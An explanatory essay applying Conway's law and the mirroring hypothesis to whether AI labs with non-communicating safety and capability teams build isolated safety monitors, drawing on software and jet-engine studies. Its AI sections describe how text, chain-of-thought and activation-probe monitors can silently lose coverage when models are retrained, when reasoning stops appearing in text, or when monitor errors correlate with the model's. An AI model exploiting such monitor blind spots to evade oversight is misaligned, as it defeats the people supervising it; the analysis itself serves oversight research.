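# Does the mirroring hypothesis predict isolated safety monitors at AI labs whose safety and capability teams do not communicate?

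## What the mirroring hypothesis says and what an isolated safety monitor would be

According to the mirroring hypothesis, organizational ties among the people who build a complex system correspond to technical dependencies among its parts. An organizational tie is a link that helps people coordinate, such as a communication channel, a shared location or a shared employer. A technical dependency exists when a change to one part may require a change to another. The best-known form of the hypothesis is Conway's law, which Melvin Conway proposed in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968) for design work of any kind, from weapon systems to computer programs.

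Companies that develop large AI models now run safety monitors, which are systems that watch a model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or internal activity for signs of harm or misbehavior. Suppose a safety team builds the monitors, a capability team trains the model to perform better, and the two teams do not communicate. The mirroring hypothesis seems to predict that these isolated teams will build an isolated monitor. Whether it does depends on what exactly the hypothesis claims and on what "isolated" means, since a monitor can be cut off from a model in one respect and closely tied to it in another.

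### Conway's argument

Conway argued that there is "no such thing as a design group which is both organized and ..." because organizing people to do the work already rules out some designs. Before a large project can start in earnest, someone has to divide the system into parts, at least provisionally, so that managers can assign the work. The managers then form a group around each part. The groups coordinate where they can, and at the end somebody combines their partial designs into one. A group cannot effectively pursue a design that requires communication paths the organization lacks, so the early division rules out some designs by the time the groups exist.

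The paper's core argument compares two graphs, which are diagrams of nodes joined by branches. One graph shows the finished system, with a node for each part and a branch between any two parts that communicate in a way that matters to how the system runs. The other shows the organization, with a node for each group and a branch between any two groups that communicate. Every part *x* has a group *X* that designed it. If a branch joins parts *x* and *y*, their designers *X* and *Y* must have negotiated an interface specification, which is an agreement on what passes between the parts and in what form. If no branch joins *x* and *y*, then *X* and *Y* had nothing to negotiate, so no branch joins them either.

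The law depends mostly on the step from a working connection to an earlier agreement. This step is useful in practice because it implies that if *X* and *Y* never communicated, *x* and *y* will have no working connection. The step from no connection to no communication is much weaker, since two groups can talk every day because they share a corridor or a manager, without their parts ever exchanging anything. Only the stronger step is needed to apply the law to teams at an AI lab that don't communicate.

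Conway put the word "proof" in quotation marks and conceded in a footnote that the claim might be trivial, depending on what counts as meaningful negotiation. For example, an engineer might build a part to fit a published specification without ever meeting the people who wrote it. The law can hardly fail if this counts as negotiation, but it has a great many exceptions if it doesn't. The same footnote also contains a reading that evidence could contradict, which is that design groups almost never compromise their own design to suit another group unless they absolutely have to.

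The paper had little evidence beyond anecdotes. In one, a contract research organization assigned five people to write a compiler (a program that translates code) for the language COBOL and three people to write one for ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three. In another, two military services were ordered to develop a common weapon system and produced one whose structure copied their organization chart. Conway later recalled that *Harvard Business Review* rejected the paper because it had not proved its thesis. The computing magazine *Datamation* printed it, and Fred Brooks gave the law its name in *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book on managing software projects.

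Conway's version of the law allows one group to design several parts of a product, so the organization's graph can be a collapsed version of the system's graph rather than a one-to-one copy. Mathematicians call this kind of structure-preserving map a homomorphism. *Conway's Law, Revised from a Mathematical Viewpoint* (Matsutani, Ohmori and colleagues, 2024) writes it as *f*: *G*<sub>S</sub> → *G*<sub>O</sub>, a map from the system's graph to the organization's. The map sends each part to the group that built it, and wherever a branch joins two parts, a branch must also join their groups. Strictly applied, this rule forbids a branch between two parts that the same group built, so the paper also defines a weaker map that lets such a branch collapse into the group's node.

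Their restatement implies that an organization cannot produce a system for which no such map exists. This happens when the system needs a connection between parts whose builders have no connection. The organization may instead produce a version without that connection.

### Alice, Bob and Carol

Lyra Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, gave the idea a formal definition that applies to firms and industries as well as to software. Their example has three tasks. Task 2 depends on Task 1, and there are no other dependencies. A technical dependency matrix records this with an X in the column of Task 1 and the row of Task 2:

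| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task 1** | * | | |
| **Task 2** | X | * | |
| **Task 3** | | | * |

Now give Task 1 to Alice, Task 2 to Bob and Task 3 to Carol. A second matrix, of organizational ties, has each person's initial on the diagonal and a pair of small letters wherever two people have a tie:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task 1** | A | | |
| **Task 2** | ab | B | |
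| **Task 3** | | | C |

The mirroring hypothesis predicts that the two matrices have entries in the same cells. Bob's task depends on Alice's, so Bob and Alice should have a tie. Carol's task has no dependencies, so Carol should have no ties to either of them.

Colfer and Baldwin describe mirroring as a way to direct people's scarce attention to where problems will turn up. They are concerned with dependencies in which one person must predict what another will do in order to choose well. For example, Bob cannot sensibly finish Task 2 without some idea of what Alice is about to do to Task 1, while Carol can ignore both of them. A modular system has many dependencies within each part and few between parts, which gives as many people as possible the same freedom as Carol.

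Communication is only one of the ties that Colfer and Baldwin count. Working in the same place makes talking easier, and sharing an employer makes people readier to cooperate and gives them a common boss who can settle disputes. A safety team and a capability team at one lab share an employer even if they never communicate, so they are less isolated from each other than teams at two unrelated firms.

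Colfer and Baldwin also address a point that Conway's argument leaves open. If two designers have not communicated, their parts can have no *effective* dependency, but a latent one may remain and cause the system to break down. A declared dependency is one that the builders know of and have agreed an interface for. A latent dependency is just as real, but the builders have not recognized it or agreed on it. Teams that do not communicate cannot declare dependencies, but any latent ones remain and are harder to find.

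### What exists and what works

Researchers have tested two claims under the name of mirroring. The descriptive claim is that organizational ties are likely to exist where technical dependencies are dense and likely to be absent where dependencies are sparse. The normative claim is that mirrored systems perform well and unmirrored systems perform badly. Either claim could be true without the other. Organizations might mirror their products out of habit and perform worse as a result, or mirroring might improve performance even though few organizations do it.

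The descriptive claim also does not establish the direction of causation. Conway thought that communication structure shapes the design. The organization theorist James Thompson, who arrived at a version of the idea at about the same time, argued that the technology should shape the organization, with managers grouping people whose tasks depend on one another. Colfer and Baldwin note that management scholars tend to treat the technology as given and the organization as changeable, while engineers tend to do the opposite. An observer at an AI lab who sees a monitor that reads only text and two teams that do not talk cannot tell which came first. The safety team may have built that monitor because nobody on the capability team would talk to them, or they may have chosen it for its simplicity, which left the two teams with little to talk about.

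Across the 142 studies reviewed, mirroring is common but has well-documented exceptions. One exception is partial mirroring, in which people know about more of the system than the part they build. *In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence* (2021), a large study that followed software projects over time, concludes that whether Conway's law holds makes little practical difference to software quality. If that carries over to AI labs, the normative claim is much weaker there, although a monitor that must track a changing model leaves less room for error than most software.

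Stol (2024), in *Teaching Theorizing in Software Engineering Research*, points out that the usual wording of the mirroring hypothesis, that loosely coupled organizations tend to develop more modular products, is a proposition about concepts. It becomes a testable hypothesis only when someone decides how to measure "loosely coupled" and "modular". For ordinary software, researchers have counted function calls, so that module A depends on module B if A calls a function in B. A monitor and a language model have no such obvious unit, and what to count depends on how the model is made and what the monitor reads.

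### How developers train a language model, and what a monitor reads

A language model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text across an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number (the reward), and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. People choose the data, the reward and the architecture (the general layout of the computation), but the algorithm sets the individual weights. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint, and each further round of training produces a new one.

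Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A model working on a programming task might write that a test is failing, consider two repairs, and choose one before it edits any file. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls the chain of thought the most informative signal now available for monitoring and says it is under significant pressure.

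Monitors differ in what they read:

- **Inputs, outputs and actions.** The monitor sees the user's request, the model's answer, and any commands or tool calls the model issues. *Loss of Oversight* treats monitoring of actions alone as a floor: it works where a harmful action is plainly incriminating, and is insufficient by itself.
- **The chain of thought.** The monitor also sees the reasoning that led to the action. It is now common for developers to use a second language model as the monitor and have it review actions, reasoning or both, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report.
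- **Activations.** While a model runs, it computes a great many intermediate numbers. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads them. In the simplest kind, the probe multiplies each number by a learned coefficient, adds up the results, and raises a flag if the total passes a threshold.

Prompts, actions and chains of thought are all text, so a monitor that reads only these is a text-only monitor. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a frozen model holds and where. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes how probes were later adapted into working monitors. It explains that they are appealing because they reuse numbers the model has already computed, which takes far less compute than running a second language model over the full text.

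In practice developers combine these. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, and then automated investigation and a human response. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which filter attempts to trick a model into harmful answers, began as stand-alone classifiers. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) cites later work that combines such external classifiers with linear probes. A lab's monitor may therefore be isolated from the model at one layer and closely tied to it at the next.

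### Three meanings of isolation

**Interface isolation** means that the monitor shares no internal parts with the model and interacts with it only through text. A text-only monitor meets this definition, but an activation probe does not. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) draws the same contrast between text-level guardrails, which operate on prompts and outputs, and activation monitors, which depend on how one specific checkpoint represents information internally. A probe's coefficients are fitted to that checkpoint's activations, and nothing in the probe's design guarantees that the same activations will mean the same thing after the next round of training.

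**Change isolation** means that the capability team can change the model without making the monitor worse. Interface isolation does not guarantee this. In ordinary software, two programs that communicate through a fixed file format can each change internally as long as the format stays the same. But a chain-of-thought monitor also needs the text it reads to reveal what the model is doing. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data all affect properties on which such monitoring relies. One of those properties is how much a model can work out without writing anything down. If that ability grows, the monitor still receives well-formed English, but the text contains less of the model's reasoning.

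A chain-of-thought monitor can have complete interface isolation and very little change isolation. Its declared dependency is the text, but it also has a latent dependency on the habits of reasoning that training happens to produce, which no interface specification covers. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls the opportunity to monitor reasoning fragile for this sort of reason, and recommends that developers consider how their development decisions affect it. Following that recommendation requires an organizational tie, because somebody who makes training decisions has to know what the monitor depends on.

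**Error independence** means that the monitor's mistakes are statistically unrelated to the model's. Suppose a model misbehaves on 2 percent of tasks and the monitor misjudges 10 percent of tasks. If the errors are independent, the chance that both go wrong on the same task is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or one in 500. If the monitor instead misjudges every task on which the model misbehaves, it catches none of the misbehavior and the chance rises to 0.02, or one in 50, even though its overall error rate is still 10 percent.

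A monitor can have the other two kinds of isolation and still lack error independence. Two models trained on similar data may overlook the same things even if they never interact. This is a practical problem because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, as monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) observe in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*.

### The prediction

Suppose Alice trains the model and Bob builds the monitor. The X in Bob's row and Alice's column must remain, because a monitor whose verdicts do not depend on the model is not monitoring it. If Alice and Bob have no channel between them, the dependency remains without the tie that should accompany it. In Matsutani and colleagues' terms, the complete system no longer maps onto the organization, which can produce only a truncated version of the system.

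Bob can avoid this problem by attaching the monitor to an interface that others have already agreed on, most obviously text. Customers and product engineers all rely on the model to accept and return text, so the capability team has strong reasons to keep that interface working regardless of Bob's needs, and Bob can use it without talking to Alice. The descriptive claim therefore predicts that where safety and capability teams do not talk, monitors will attach to existing interfaces and will mostly be text-only. Activation probes should be rare at such labs, because someone building a probe needs to know which internal numbers to read, have access to them, and be warned when a new checkpoint is coming.

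This prediction has the weakness found in Conway's footnote. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anybody can download them, run the model and train a probe on its activations without speaking to the people who trained it. The published file serves as an existing interface, so a probe built this way does not refute the prediction. But if every source of access counts as an interface, nothing could refute it. The fairest test is whether a safety team can build a probe *and keep it accurate* through successive versions of a model with no channel to the people making the changes. A probe that met those conditions would be a clear counterexample.

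The normative claim predicts that a monitor that relies on more than the existing interface will work badly if the teams do not talk. An activation probe relies on more, and so does a chain-of-thought monitor, insofar as it needs the reasoning to stay informative. The mechanism would be a latent dependency, in which Alice changes the reward or the architecture for reasons unrelated to monitoring and Bob's monitor gets worse. Because the dependency runs mainly one way, Alice may see no symptom, since the model still runs and probably runs better. Bob may see none either, because a monitor raises no alerts both when it has stopped detecting a problem and when there is no problem to detect.

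A monitor that stays within the existing interface, such as a text-only monitor between teams that do not communicate, counts as mirrored. According to the normative claim, mirrored systems should perform well. But the studies behind that claim measure the performance of organizations and products. They offer limited reassurance about such a monitor, because it can be cheap, stable and easy to maintain while missing most of the problems it should catch.

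Of the three meanings of isolation, the hypothesis predicts only interface isolation. It does not guarantee change isolation, because latent dependencies can pass through text as well as through activations. It makes no prediction about error independence, because mirroring concerns dependencies between parts, while shared mistakes can come from a common source, such as training data or an underlying model that Alice and Bob each adopted without communicating.

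## Five pairs of software products built by firms and by open-source communities

Conway supported his law with anecdotes. The best-known direct test came more than forty years later, in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012). It compared five pairs of software products of the same kind, one built by a close-knit team and the other by a scattered open-source community. In every pair, the community's product was more modular. This supports the descriptive claim that technical structure corresponds to organizational structure. How far it applies to two teams inside an AI lab depends on why the communities' products were more modular, which the comparison does not establish.

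### The same job, two kinds of organization

A product's structure depends partly on its function. Comparing a community's word processor with a company's database would not show whether a structural difference came from the builders or from what the software does. MacCormack and colleagues therefore matched products that did the same job and, where possible, had a similar number of source code files. They used size as a rough control for the number of features.

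Matching also helps show the direction of causation. If a product's function determines its technical dependencies and organizations adapt to them, two organizations that build the same product should arrive at similar designs. The designs should differ if organizations shape their products, as Conway thought.

The two kinds of organization differ in what organization theorists call coupling. In a tightly coupled organization, people share explicit goals, work in one place, follow a plan and answer to managers with formal authority, and outsiders cannot simply join. In a loosely coupled one, people have varied goals, join voluntarily, work far apart, act independently and gain influence through the quality of their work. Commercial software firms are close to the tight extreme because they put small, full-time teams on a product. Open-source communities publish their code and let anyone modify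 it, and the successful ones are close to the loose extreme. The credits file of GnuCash, an open-source personal finance program, lists 138 contributors, whose email addresses suggest 76 organizations in 27 countries. A "handful" of programmers at one location wrote the version of its commercial counterpart, MyBooks, that the researchers examined.

### From function calls to propagation cost

MacCormack and colleagues treated each source file as one part of the system, because managers usually assign work to programmers by the file. Files contain functions, which are sets of instructions for specific tasks, and a function call is an instruction to run one of them. If a function in file 1 calls a function in file 2, file 1 depends on file 2, but file 2 does not depend on file 1 unless it also calls a function there. The researchers used a commercial tool to extract these calls from the code,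 then recorded them in a matrix with a row and a column for every file, like the one for Alice, Bob and Carol but with hundreds or thousands of rows.

Counting the calls is not enough, because the effects of a change can travel through a chain of files. The researchers therefore calculated each product's propagation cost, which is the average share of its parts that a change to one part could affect, directly or through a chain. They explain the calculation with a system of six parts in which A calls B and C, B calls D, C calls E, and E calls F. The dependency matrix *M* has a 1 wherever the part in the row calls the part in the column, and a 0 everywhere else. Here an X stands for each 1, and the empty cells are zeros:

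| *M* | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | | X | X | | | |
| **B** | | | | X | | |
| **C** | | | | | X | |
| **D** | | | | | | |
| **E** | | | | | | X |
| **F** | | | | | | |

Multiplying *M* by itself gives *M*², which has an entry for every chain of exactly two calls. There are three of these: A to D through B, A to E through C, and C to F through E. The next power, *M*³, has a single entry, for the chain from A through C and E to F. *M*⁴ is empty because no chain is longer than three calls. The calculation also includes *M*⁰, which pairs each part with itself, since a change to a part always affects that part. Adding all of these together gives the visibility matrix, *V* = *M*⁰ + *M*¹ + *M*² + *M*³ + *M*⁴:

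| *V* | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | X | X | X | X | X | X |
| **B** | | X | | X | | |
| **C** | | | X | | X | X |
| **D** | | | | X | | |
| **E** | | | | | X | X |
| **F** | | | | | | X |

The matrix powers contribute 6, 5, 3, 1 and 0 entries, so 15 of the 36 cells are filled and the propagation cost is 15/36, or about 42 percent. Each column lists the parts that a change to one part could affect. A change to F could affect A, C, E and F itself, while a change to A could affect only A. On average, a change could affect 2.5 of the six parts, which is the same 42 percent.

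If F also called A, then A, C, E and F would form a loop in which each depends on all the others. This one extra call would raise the number of filled cells from 15 to 27 and the propagation cost from 42 to 75 percent. Two products with similar numbers of direct dependencies can therefore have very different propagation costs.

### The results for each pair

The sample covers five types of product but has six comparisons, because the researchers matched Linux, an open-source operating system, with two commercial systems. Solaris, from Sun Microsystems, was the natural counterpart but was much larger than any version of Linux, so they also compared XNU, the core of Apple's Mac operating system, with an earlier version of Linux of about the same size.

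| Product type | Loosely coupled | Propagation cost | Tightly coupled | Propagation cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash | 7.7% | MyBooks | 47.1% | 6.1 |
| Word processor | AbiWord | 8.3% | StarWriter | 41.8% | 5.1 |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric | 23.6% | StarCalc | 54.3% | 2.3 |
| Operating system | Linux 2.6.8 | 7.2% | Solaris | 22.6% | 3.1 |
| Operating system | Linux 2.1.32 | 7.2% | XNU | 24.8% | 3.4 |
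| Database | MySQL | 11.3% | Berkeley DB | 43.2% | 3.8 |

The paper's abstract puts the difference at "up to a factor of eight", but the largest ratio in its results is about 6.1, for GnuCash and MyBooks. Smaller ratios still matter in practice. A change to an average file in Solaris could affect about 2,700 of its 12,080 files, compared with about 480 of 6,675 in Linux. Size probably doesn't explain this gap. In every codebase the researchers had analyzed, propagation cost stayed constant or fell as the product grew, so Solaris should, if anything, have had the lower propagation cost.

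The number of direct dependencies doesn't explain the results either. Gnumeric has proportionally more of them than StarCalc, yet its propagation cost is less than half as high. The two products differ in how their dependencies connect to one another, which is hard to see from inside a project. The commercial managers MacCormack and colleagues worked with almost always believed that their designs were highly modular. If software managers misjudge dependencies that a tool can extract from the code, safety and capability teams could easily miss the ones between a monitor and a model.

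### How much five pairs can establish

If chance decided which product in a pair was more modular, the probability that the open-source product would be more modular in all five pairs would be 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. This is below the conventional threshold of 5 percent, but it assumes that the five results are independent. StarWriter and StarCalc were part of the same company's office suite, so that company's habits may explain both results. Counting them as a single result raises the probability to 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent.

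The researchers also compared the individual files in each pair and found differences too large to attribute to chance. But one design decision can change the figures for many files at once, as the extra call from F to A would, so the files in a product are not separate trials of the hypothesis. The file-level tests show that the two products in each pair differ, but the evidence that organization explains the difference comes from only five product types.

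Companies rarely let outsiders read their code, so the researchers often had to use substitutes. For StarWriter and StarCalc, they analyzed the first open-source release of each program as a stand-in for the company's code. Berkeley DB had an open-source license, but they classed it as tightly coupled because a few developers who worked closely together had written it. MySQL, classed as loosely coupled, had a corporate sponsor and about 60 developers in 25 countries, most of whom worked from home. The database pair therefore contrasts a small, close group with a dispersed one more than it contrasts a firm with volunteers, which makes it a better guide to the effect of working apart than one would expect from the table's headings.

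Timing could also have contributed to the differences. The MyBooks code dates from the early 1990s, while the GnuCash project began in 1997, so GnuCash's developers may have learned from earlier products. MacCormack and colleagues respond by pointing to Linux and Solaris, which appeared within about a year of each other and both drew on the older Unix system. Those two still differ by a factor of three. The researchers did not check that the products in each pair offered the same features, so different features may explain some of the remaining differences.

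Gnumeric's propagation cost is at least twice that of any other open-source product in the sample. The researchers considered that spreadsheets might need more connections, which would fit with StarCalc, another spreadsheet, having the highest propagation cost of all. They also found that one person had made almost 40 percent of the recorded changes to Gnumeric, and four people had made about 70 percent. In Apache, an open-source web server with a propagation cost below 1 percent, the four most active people had made less than 25 percent. The researchers concluded that Gnumeric's developers were a more tightly coupled group than those of most open-source products, which fits the mirroring hypothesis.

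This explanation is plausible, but the researchers looked for it only after seeing an awkward result. It also weakens the spreadsheet pair as a test. If a few people wrote most of Gnumeric, the pair compares two fairly close-knit groups whose products still differ by a factor of 2.3, so a gap of that size can apparently arise without a sharp contrast in organization.

*A Tale of Four Kernels* (Spinellis, 2008) examined some of the same software and reached a very different conclusion. It compared the cores of two open-source operating systems, Linux and FreeBSD, with those of Solaris and Windows on dozens of measures of code quality. The four scored about equally overall. Spinellis concluded that a working system's structure mainly reflects its engineering requirements, and that the influence of the development process is "marginal, if any." Linux did well on several measures of code structure,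 but on one measure of the connections between files, Solaris scored better than Linux and FreeBSD came last by a wide margin.

The two studies can both be right. Most of Spinellis's measures concern the inside of a file or function, and the measure of connections between files counts direct references, while propagation cost counts whole chains of references. Spinellis's results therefore don't reveal that Linux and Solaris differ threefold in how far changes can spread. MacCormack and colleagues' finding concerns only this one property of software, and it does not show that organizations affect every aspect of a design.

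### Whether volunteers make code modular or choose modular code

MacCormack and colleagues did not measure communication. They inferred from how open-source communities work that most contributors never meet, and suggested that fewer connections form between modules as a result. In a firm, a programmer can ask a nearby colleague how another module works and use that knowledge to make the product faster, which adds a dependency. This is Conway's mechanism, the one relevant to safety and capability teams that do not communicate.

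The researchers also offered an explanation that doesn't directly involve communication. The founders of an open-source project may make it modular on purpose, because volunteers can't contribute if they have to understand the whole program. A firm that pays its programmers has less need to make contributing easy, and may care more about speed.

A third possibility poses the greatest difficulty for a causal reading. Suppose the first versions of open-source programs are no more modular than those of commercial ones, but volunteers join the projects where they can do useful work without learning the whole program. The modular projects then grow and the others stall. Anyone who later studies large, successful open-source projects will find them modular, even if the way their contributors communicate had no effect on the design.

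Baldwin, one of the three researchers, had already developed the theory behind this objection. Baldwin (2004), in *The Architecture of Cooperation*, argued that developers can judge from early releases how modular a program is, and that this influences whether they contribute. Baldwin and Clark (2006), in *The Architecture of Participation*, showed that more modular code gives developers a stronger incentive to join a project and stay, because it creates opportunities to exchange useful work. MacCormack and colleagues accept that such selection probably contributed to their results. Their sampling would have strengthened its effect, since they included only open-source projects with many users and at least about 300 source files, which excluded tangled projects that never attracted volunteers.

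Gnumeric fits this account as well as it fits Conway's law. Its yearly number of contributors fell from a peak of more than 50 to between 10 and 15. MacCormack and colleagues note that people may have left because of the design, since newcomers had to understand much of the program before they could change it safely. If so, the tightly connected code made the group small, which is the reverse of the causation in Conway's law.

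The web browser Mozilla provides more direct evidence of selection. Colfer and Baldwin recount that open-source developers rejected its original code, from the software company Netscape, as too complex. A team at Netscape then redesigned the code to do the same things with a more modular structure. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2006) tracked this redesign in an earlier comparison of Mozilla with Linux. The redesign shows that a team inside a firm can produce a modular design when it sets out to, which a strict reading of Conway's law would rule out.

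Conway's mechanism still has some support from a computer simulation. In *How Artifact-Based and Authority-Based Coordination Affect Propagation Costs in Open Source Software*, Zaggl (2025) compared simulated developers who coordinate only through shared code with those who work under an authority. The first group generally produced software with lower propagation costs. This makes it more plausible that a lack of direct interaction can make software modular, but a simulation cannot establish how much this contributed to the difference between GnuCash and MyBooks. The wider evidence on open-source projects supports Conway less, since most studies do not show mirroring.

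All three processes probably contributed, in unknown proportions. Researchers could learn more by following many projects, including failed ones, from their first release and checking whether the code became more modular as scattered contributors joined or was already modular when they arrived.

### Two teams inside one firm

If selection explains most of the difference, the study gives little reason to expect an isolated monitor at an AI lab. Volunteers can ignore a tangled program and work on another one, but a safety team has to monitor the model its company has trained. The study would be more relevant if developers deliberately made the open-source products modular, because a safety team that expects no help from the capability team has good reason to design a monitor that works without it. The study supports the prediction most directly if the lack of communication itself made the open-source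 products modular.

MacCormack and colleagues compared whole organizations. They did not check whether the parts built by two teams within a firm were connected when the teams never talked. The organizations differed in goals, membership, authority, location and behavior at the same time, and the researchers say they cannot tell which of these mattered most.

The study's scheme would class an AI lab as tightly coupled even if its safety and capability teams never spoke, which is a serious problem for applying the results there. If a shared employer and shared managers produce dense dependencies, the study suggests that the monitor and the model will be closely connected even when the two teams do not speak, but it suggests the opposite if communication produces them. Cutting off communication also removes only one of the pressures against separation. Colfer and Baldwin observe that modules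 inside firms very commonly collapse into one large interconnected system, because communication, shared location and willingness to cooperate all work against strict separation.

Open-source contributors can also read one another's code, which an isolated safety team may not be able to do with the capability team's. Somebody who has never exchanged a message with whoever wrote a Linux file can still open it, see what its functions do and notice when they change. In these communities, loose coupling therefore means that contributors have few personal ties but full access to one another's work. A safety team with no channel to the capability team might lack both personal ties and access.

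The study's measure would also miss some of the dependencies that matter most for a monitor. It detects function calls between files, and a monitor that reads only text may never call the model's internal code. The monitor would then look almost perfectly separate from the model, even if it had a hidden dependency on the model through the text.

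## What happened when builders of connected parts did not talk: a jet engine, a commercial software project and Windows Vista

The comparison of firms with open-source communities could not isolate the effect of communication, because the two kinds of organization differed in many other ways. Other researchers have studied single organizations, where everyone had the same employer but only some builders of connected parts talked to each other. These cases are much closer to that of a safety team and a capability team at one AI lab.

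### A jet engine with a team for every component

*The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development* (Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles, 2004) is a study of the detailed design of the PW4098, a large commercial aircraft engine made by Pratt & Whitney. The engine had eight systems, such as the fan and the combustion chamber, which the company divided into 54 components. Each component had its own design team, and the company grouped the teams by system, so the organization chart matched the engine's structure. Six other teams had no component of their own and worked on making the engine function as a whole.

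Because each team had exactly one component, the researchers could build the two matrices from the Alice, Bob and Carol example for the whole engine. For the first matrix, they asked engineers who knew the engine well which components depended on each other. They recorded a design interface wherever one component constrained the shape of another or passed forces, material, energy or signals to it. In the low-pressure turbine, for example, vibration can travel from the vanes to the blades, so the blade team has to know what the vane team is doing. For the second matrix, they surveyed the teams to find out which other teams each had asked for technical information during the design phase.

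Both matrices have a direction, so 54 components allow 54 × 53 = 2,862 possible links. Leaving out the six integration teams, who talked to almost everyone, the two matrices overlapped like this:

| | Design interface | No design interface |
|---|---|---|
| **Teams interacted** | 349 | 74 |
| **Teams did not interact** | 220 | 2,219 |

In 90 percent of the cells, the interface and the interaction were either both present or both absent. This figure overstates the mirroring, because most pairs of components had no interface and most pairs of teams had no reason to talk. Teams interacted on 61 percent of the interfaces and in only 3 percent of the cells without one, which strongly supports the descriptive claim as a tendency. But 220 of the 569 interfaces, or 39 percent, had no matching interaction, even though the company had organized its teams to match the product.

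Gaps were more common at the boundaries between groups, where 52 percent of interfaces had no matching interaction. Sosa and colleagues expected these boundaries to weaken the link between interfaces and interactions. Interfaces and interactions were both dense within groups, which made matches there more likely to begin with. After allowing for this in their statistical models, however, they found that the link was stronger across boundaries, perhaps because engineers talked to other groups mainly when they had a technical reason to. A manager looking for gaps would still have found proportionally more at the boundaries.

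The researchers rated each interface on five types of dependency and classed it as strong or weak by the total. Teams failed to interact on 47 percent of the weak interfaces and 28 percent of the strong ones. Across group boundaries, however, the researchers found no evidence in their models that teams were more likely to cover a strong interface than a weak one. Engineers said in follow-up interviews that they had thought many strong interfaces with other groups were weak, so nobody had planned for them.

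### What the missing conversations cost

Many of the 220 gaps did little harm. Teams in the same group often learned what they needed through a third team that talked to both. When teams missed a weak interface across a boundary, the engine usually lost very little performance or durability, although even a small loss could become expensive over its life of 25 to 30 years.

Two of the program's major setbacks happened because teams working on different systems had not dealt with a strong interface between their components. In one case, excessive loads badly damaged hardware in early tests, and the company had to redesign components and rebuild test engines. In the other, excessive loads shortened the life of a critical component, and nobody discovered this until the first engines had entered service. The second problem cost substantially more to fix because it affected engines in production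 as well as those in testing.

Pratt & Whitney's teams regularly updated a Component Requirements Document, which broke the engine's requirements down to the level of systems and was meant to prevent such problems by getting groups to talk. In two cases, teams followed the stated requirements and saw no need to meet. Meeting would have shown them that loads were passing between their components in ways the document did not list. Their confidence in the document, which covered the declared dependencies, made them less likely to find the latent ones. A safety team could make the same mistake if it builds a monitor on the model's text output and treats that text as the whole interface.

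Of the 74 interactions without a known interface, 25 connected teams from different modular systems, meaning systems whose interfaces were mostly with a few physical neighbors. Many of these conversations concerned real interfaces that the design experts had not identified, so the teams learned that the dependencies existed by talking. Some teams had used their experience of earlier engines to look for trouble before the tests. Pratt & Whitney later created dedicated teams, or extended the duties of existing ones, to manage critical interfaces of this kind on its next engine.

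The study covers one engine at one company and has no systematic measure of the harm each gap caused. The two setbacks came to light because they were serious, so they do not show how often a missing conversation causes harm. The program also set new industry standards for development speed and cost despite its 220 gaps. But experts supplied the list of interfaces and could not include dependencies they did not know about, so the true number of gaps was probably higher.

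The engine also shows a limit of Conway's claim that parts have no working connection if their builders never communicate. Programmers who never talk can leave out a call between their programs, but vibration passes between engine parts whether or not their designers have agreed on an interface. A monitor's dependency on a model is more like vibration than like a function call, because it exists even if the two teams never talk.

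### Measuring how much of the needed coordination took place

In a software project, dependencies are harder to list and they keep changing. In papers from 2006 and 2008, Marcelo Cataldo and several collaborators developed a way to calculate from a project's records who needed to coordinate with whom. Their measure, socio-technical congruence, is the share of the needed coordination that took place. *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* (Cataldo and Herbsleb, 2013) applied the measure to a second company and to software failures as well as completion times.

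The calculation starts with two matrices. The task assignment matrix, *T*<sub>A</sub>, records which programmer edited which file. The task dependency matrix, *T*<sub>D</sub>, records how many times each pair of files changed together in earlier tasks, with each file's own changes on the diagonal. Multiplying them gives the coordination requirements, a matrix with a row and a column for each programmer: *C*<sub>R</sub> = *T*<sub>A</sub> × *T*<sub>D</sub> × *T*<sub>A</sub><sup>T</sup>, where the superscript T means that the rows and columns of *T*<sub>A</sub> are swapped.

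Suppose Dana edits file 1, Eli edits file 2, Farah edits files 2 and 3, and Gus edits file 3. File 1 has changed five times in the past, file 2 six times and file 3 three times. Files 1 and 2 changed together on four of those occasions, while file 3 has never changed together with either of the others. The coordination requirements are then:

| *C*<sub>R</sub> | Dana | Eli | Farah | Gus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
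| **Dana** | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **Eli** | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| **Farah** | 4 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| **Gus** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The diagonal can be ignored because it pairs each person with themselves. Four pairs have a number above zero, which means they need to coordinate: Dana and Eli, Dana and Farah, Eli and Farah, and Farah and Gus. Suppose Dana and Eli are on one team, Farah and Gus are on another, and people coordinate only within their team. Two of the four necessary links then exist, so congruence is 2/4 = 0.5. If Farah moved to Dana and Eli's team, three would exist and congruence would rise to 0.75. Conversations between Dana and Gus would not change congruence, because their work does not require any.

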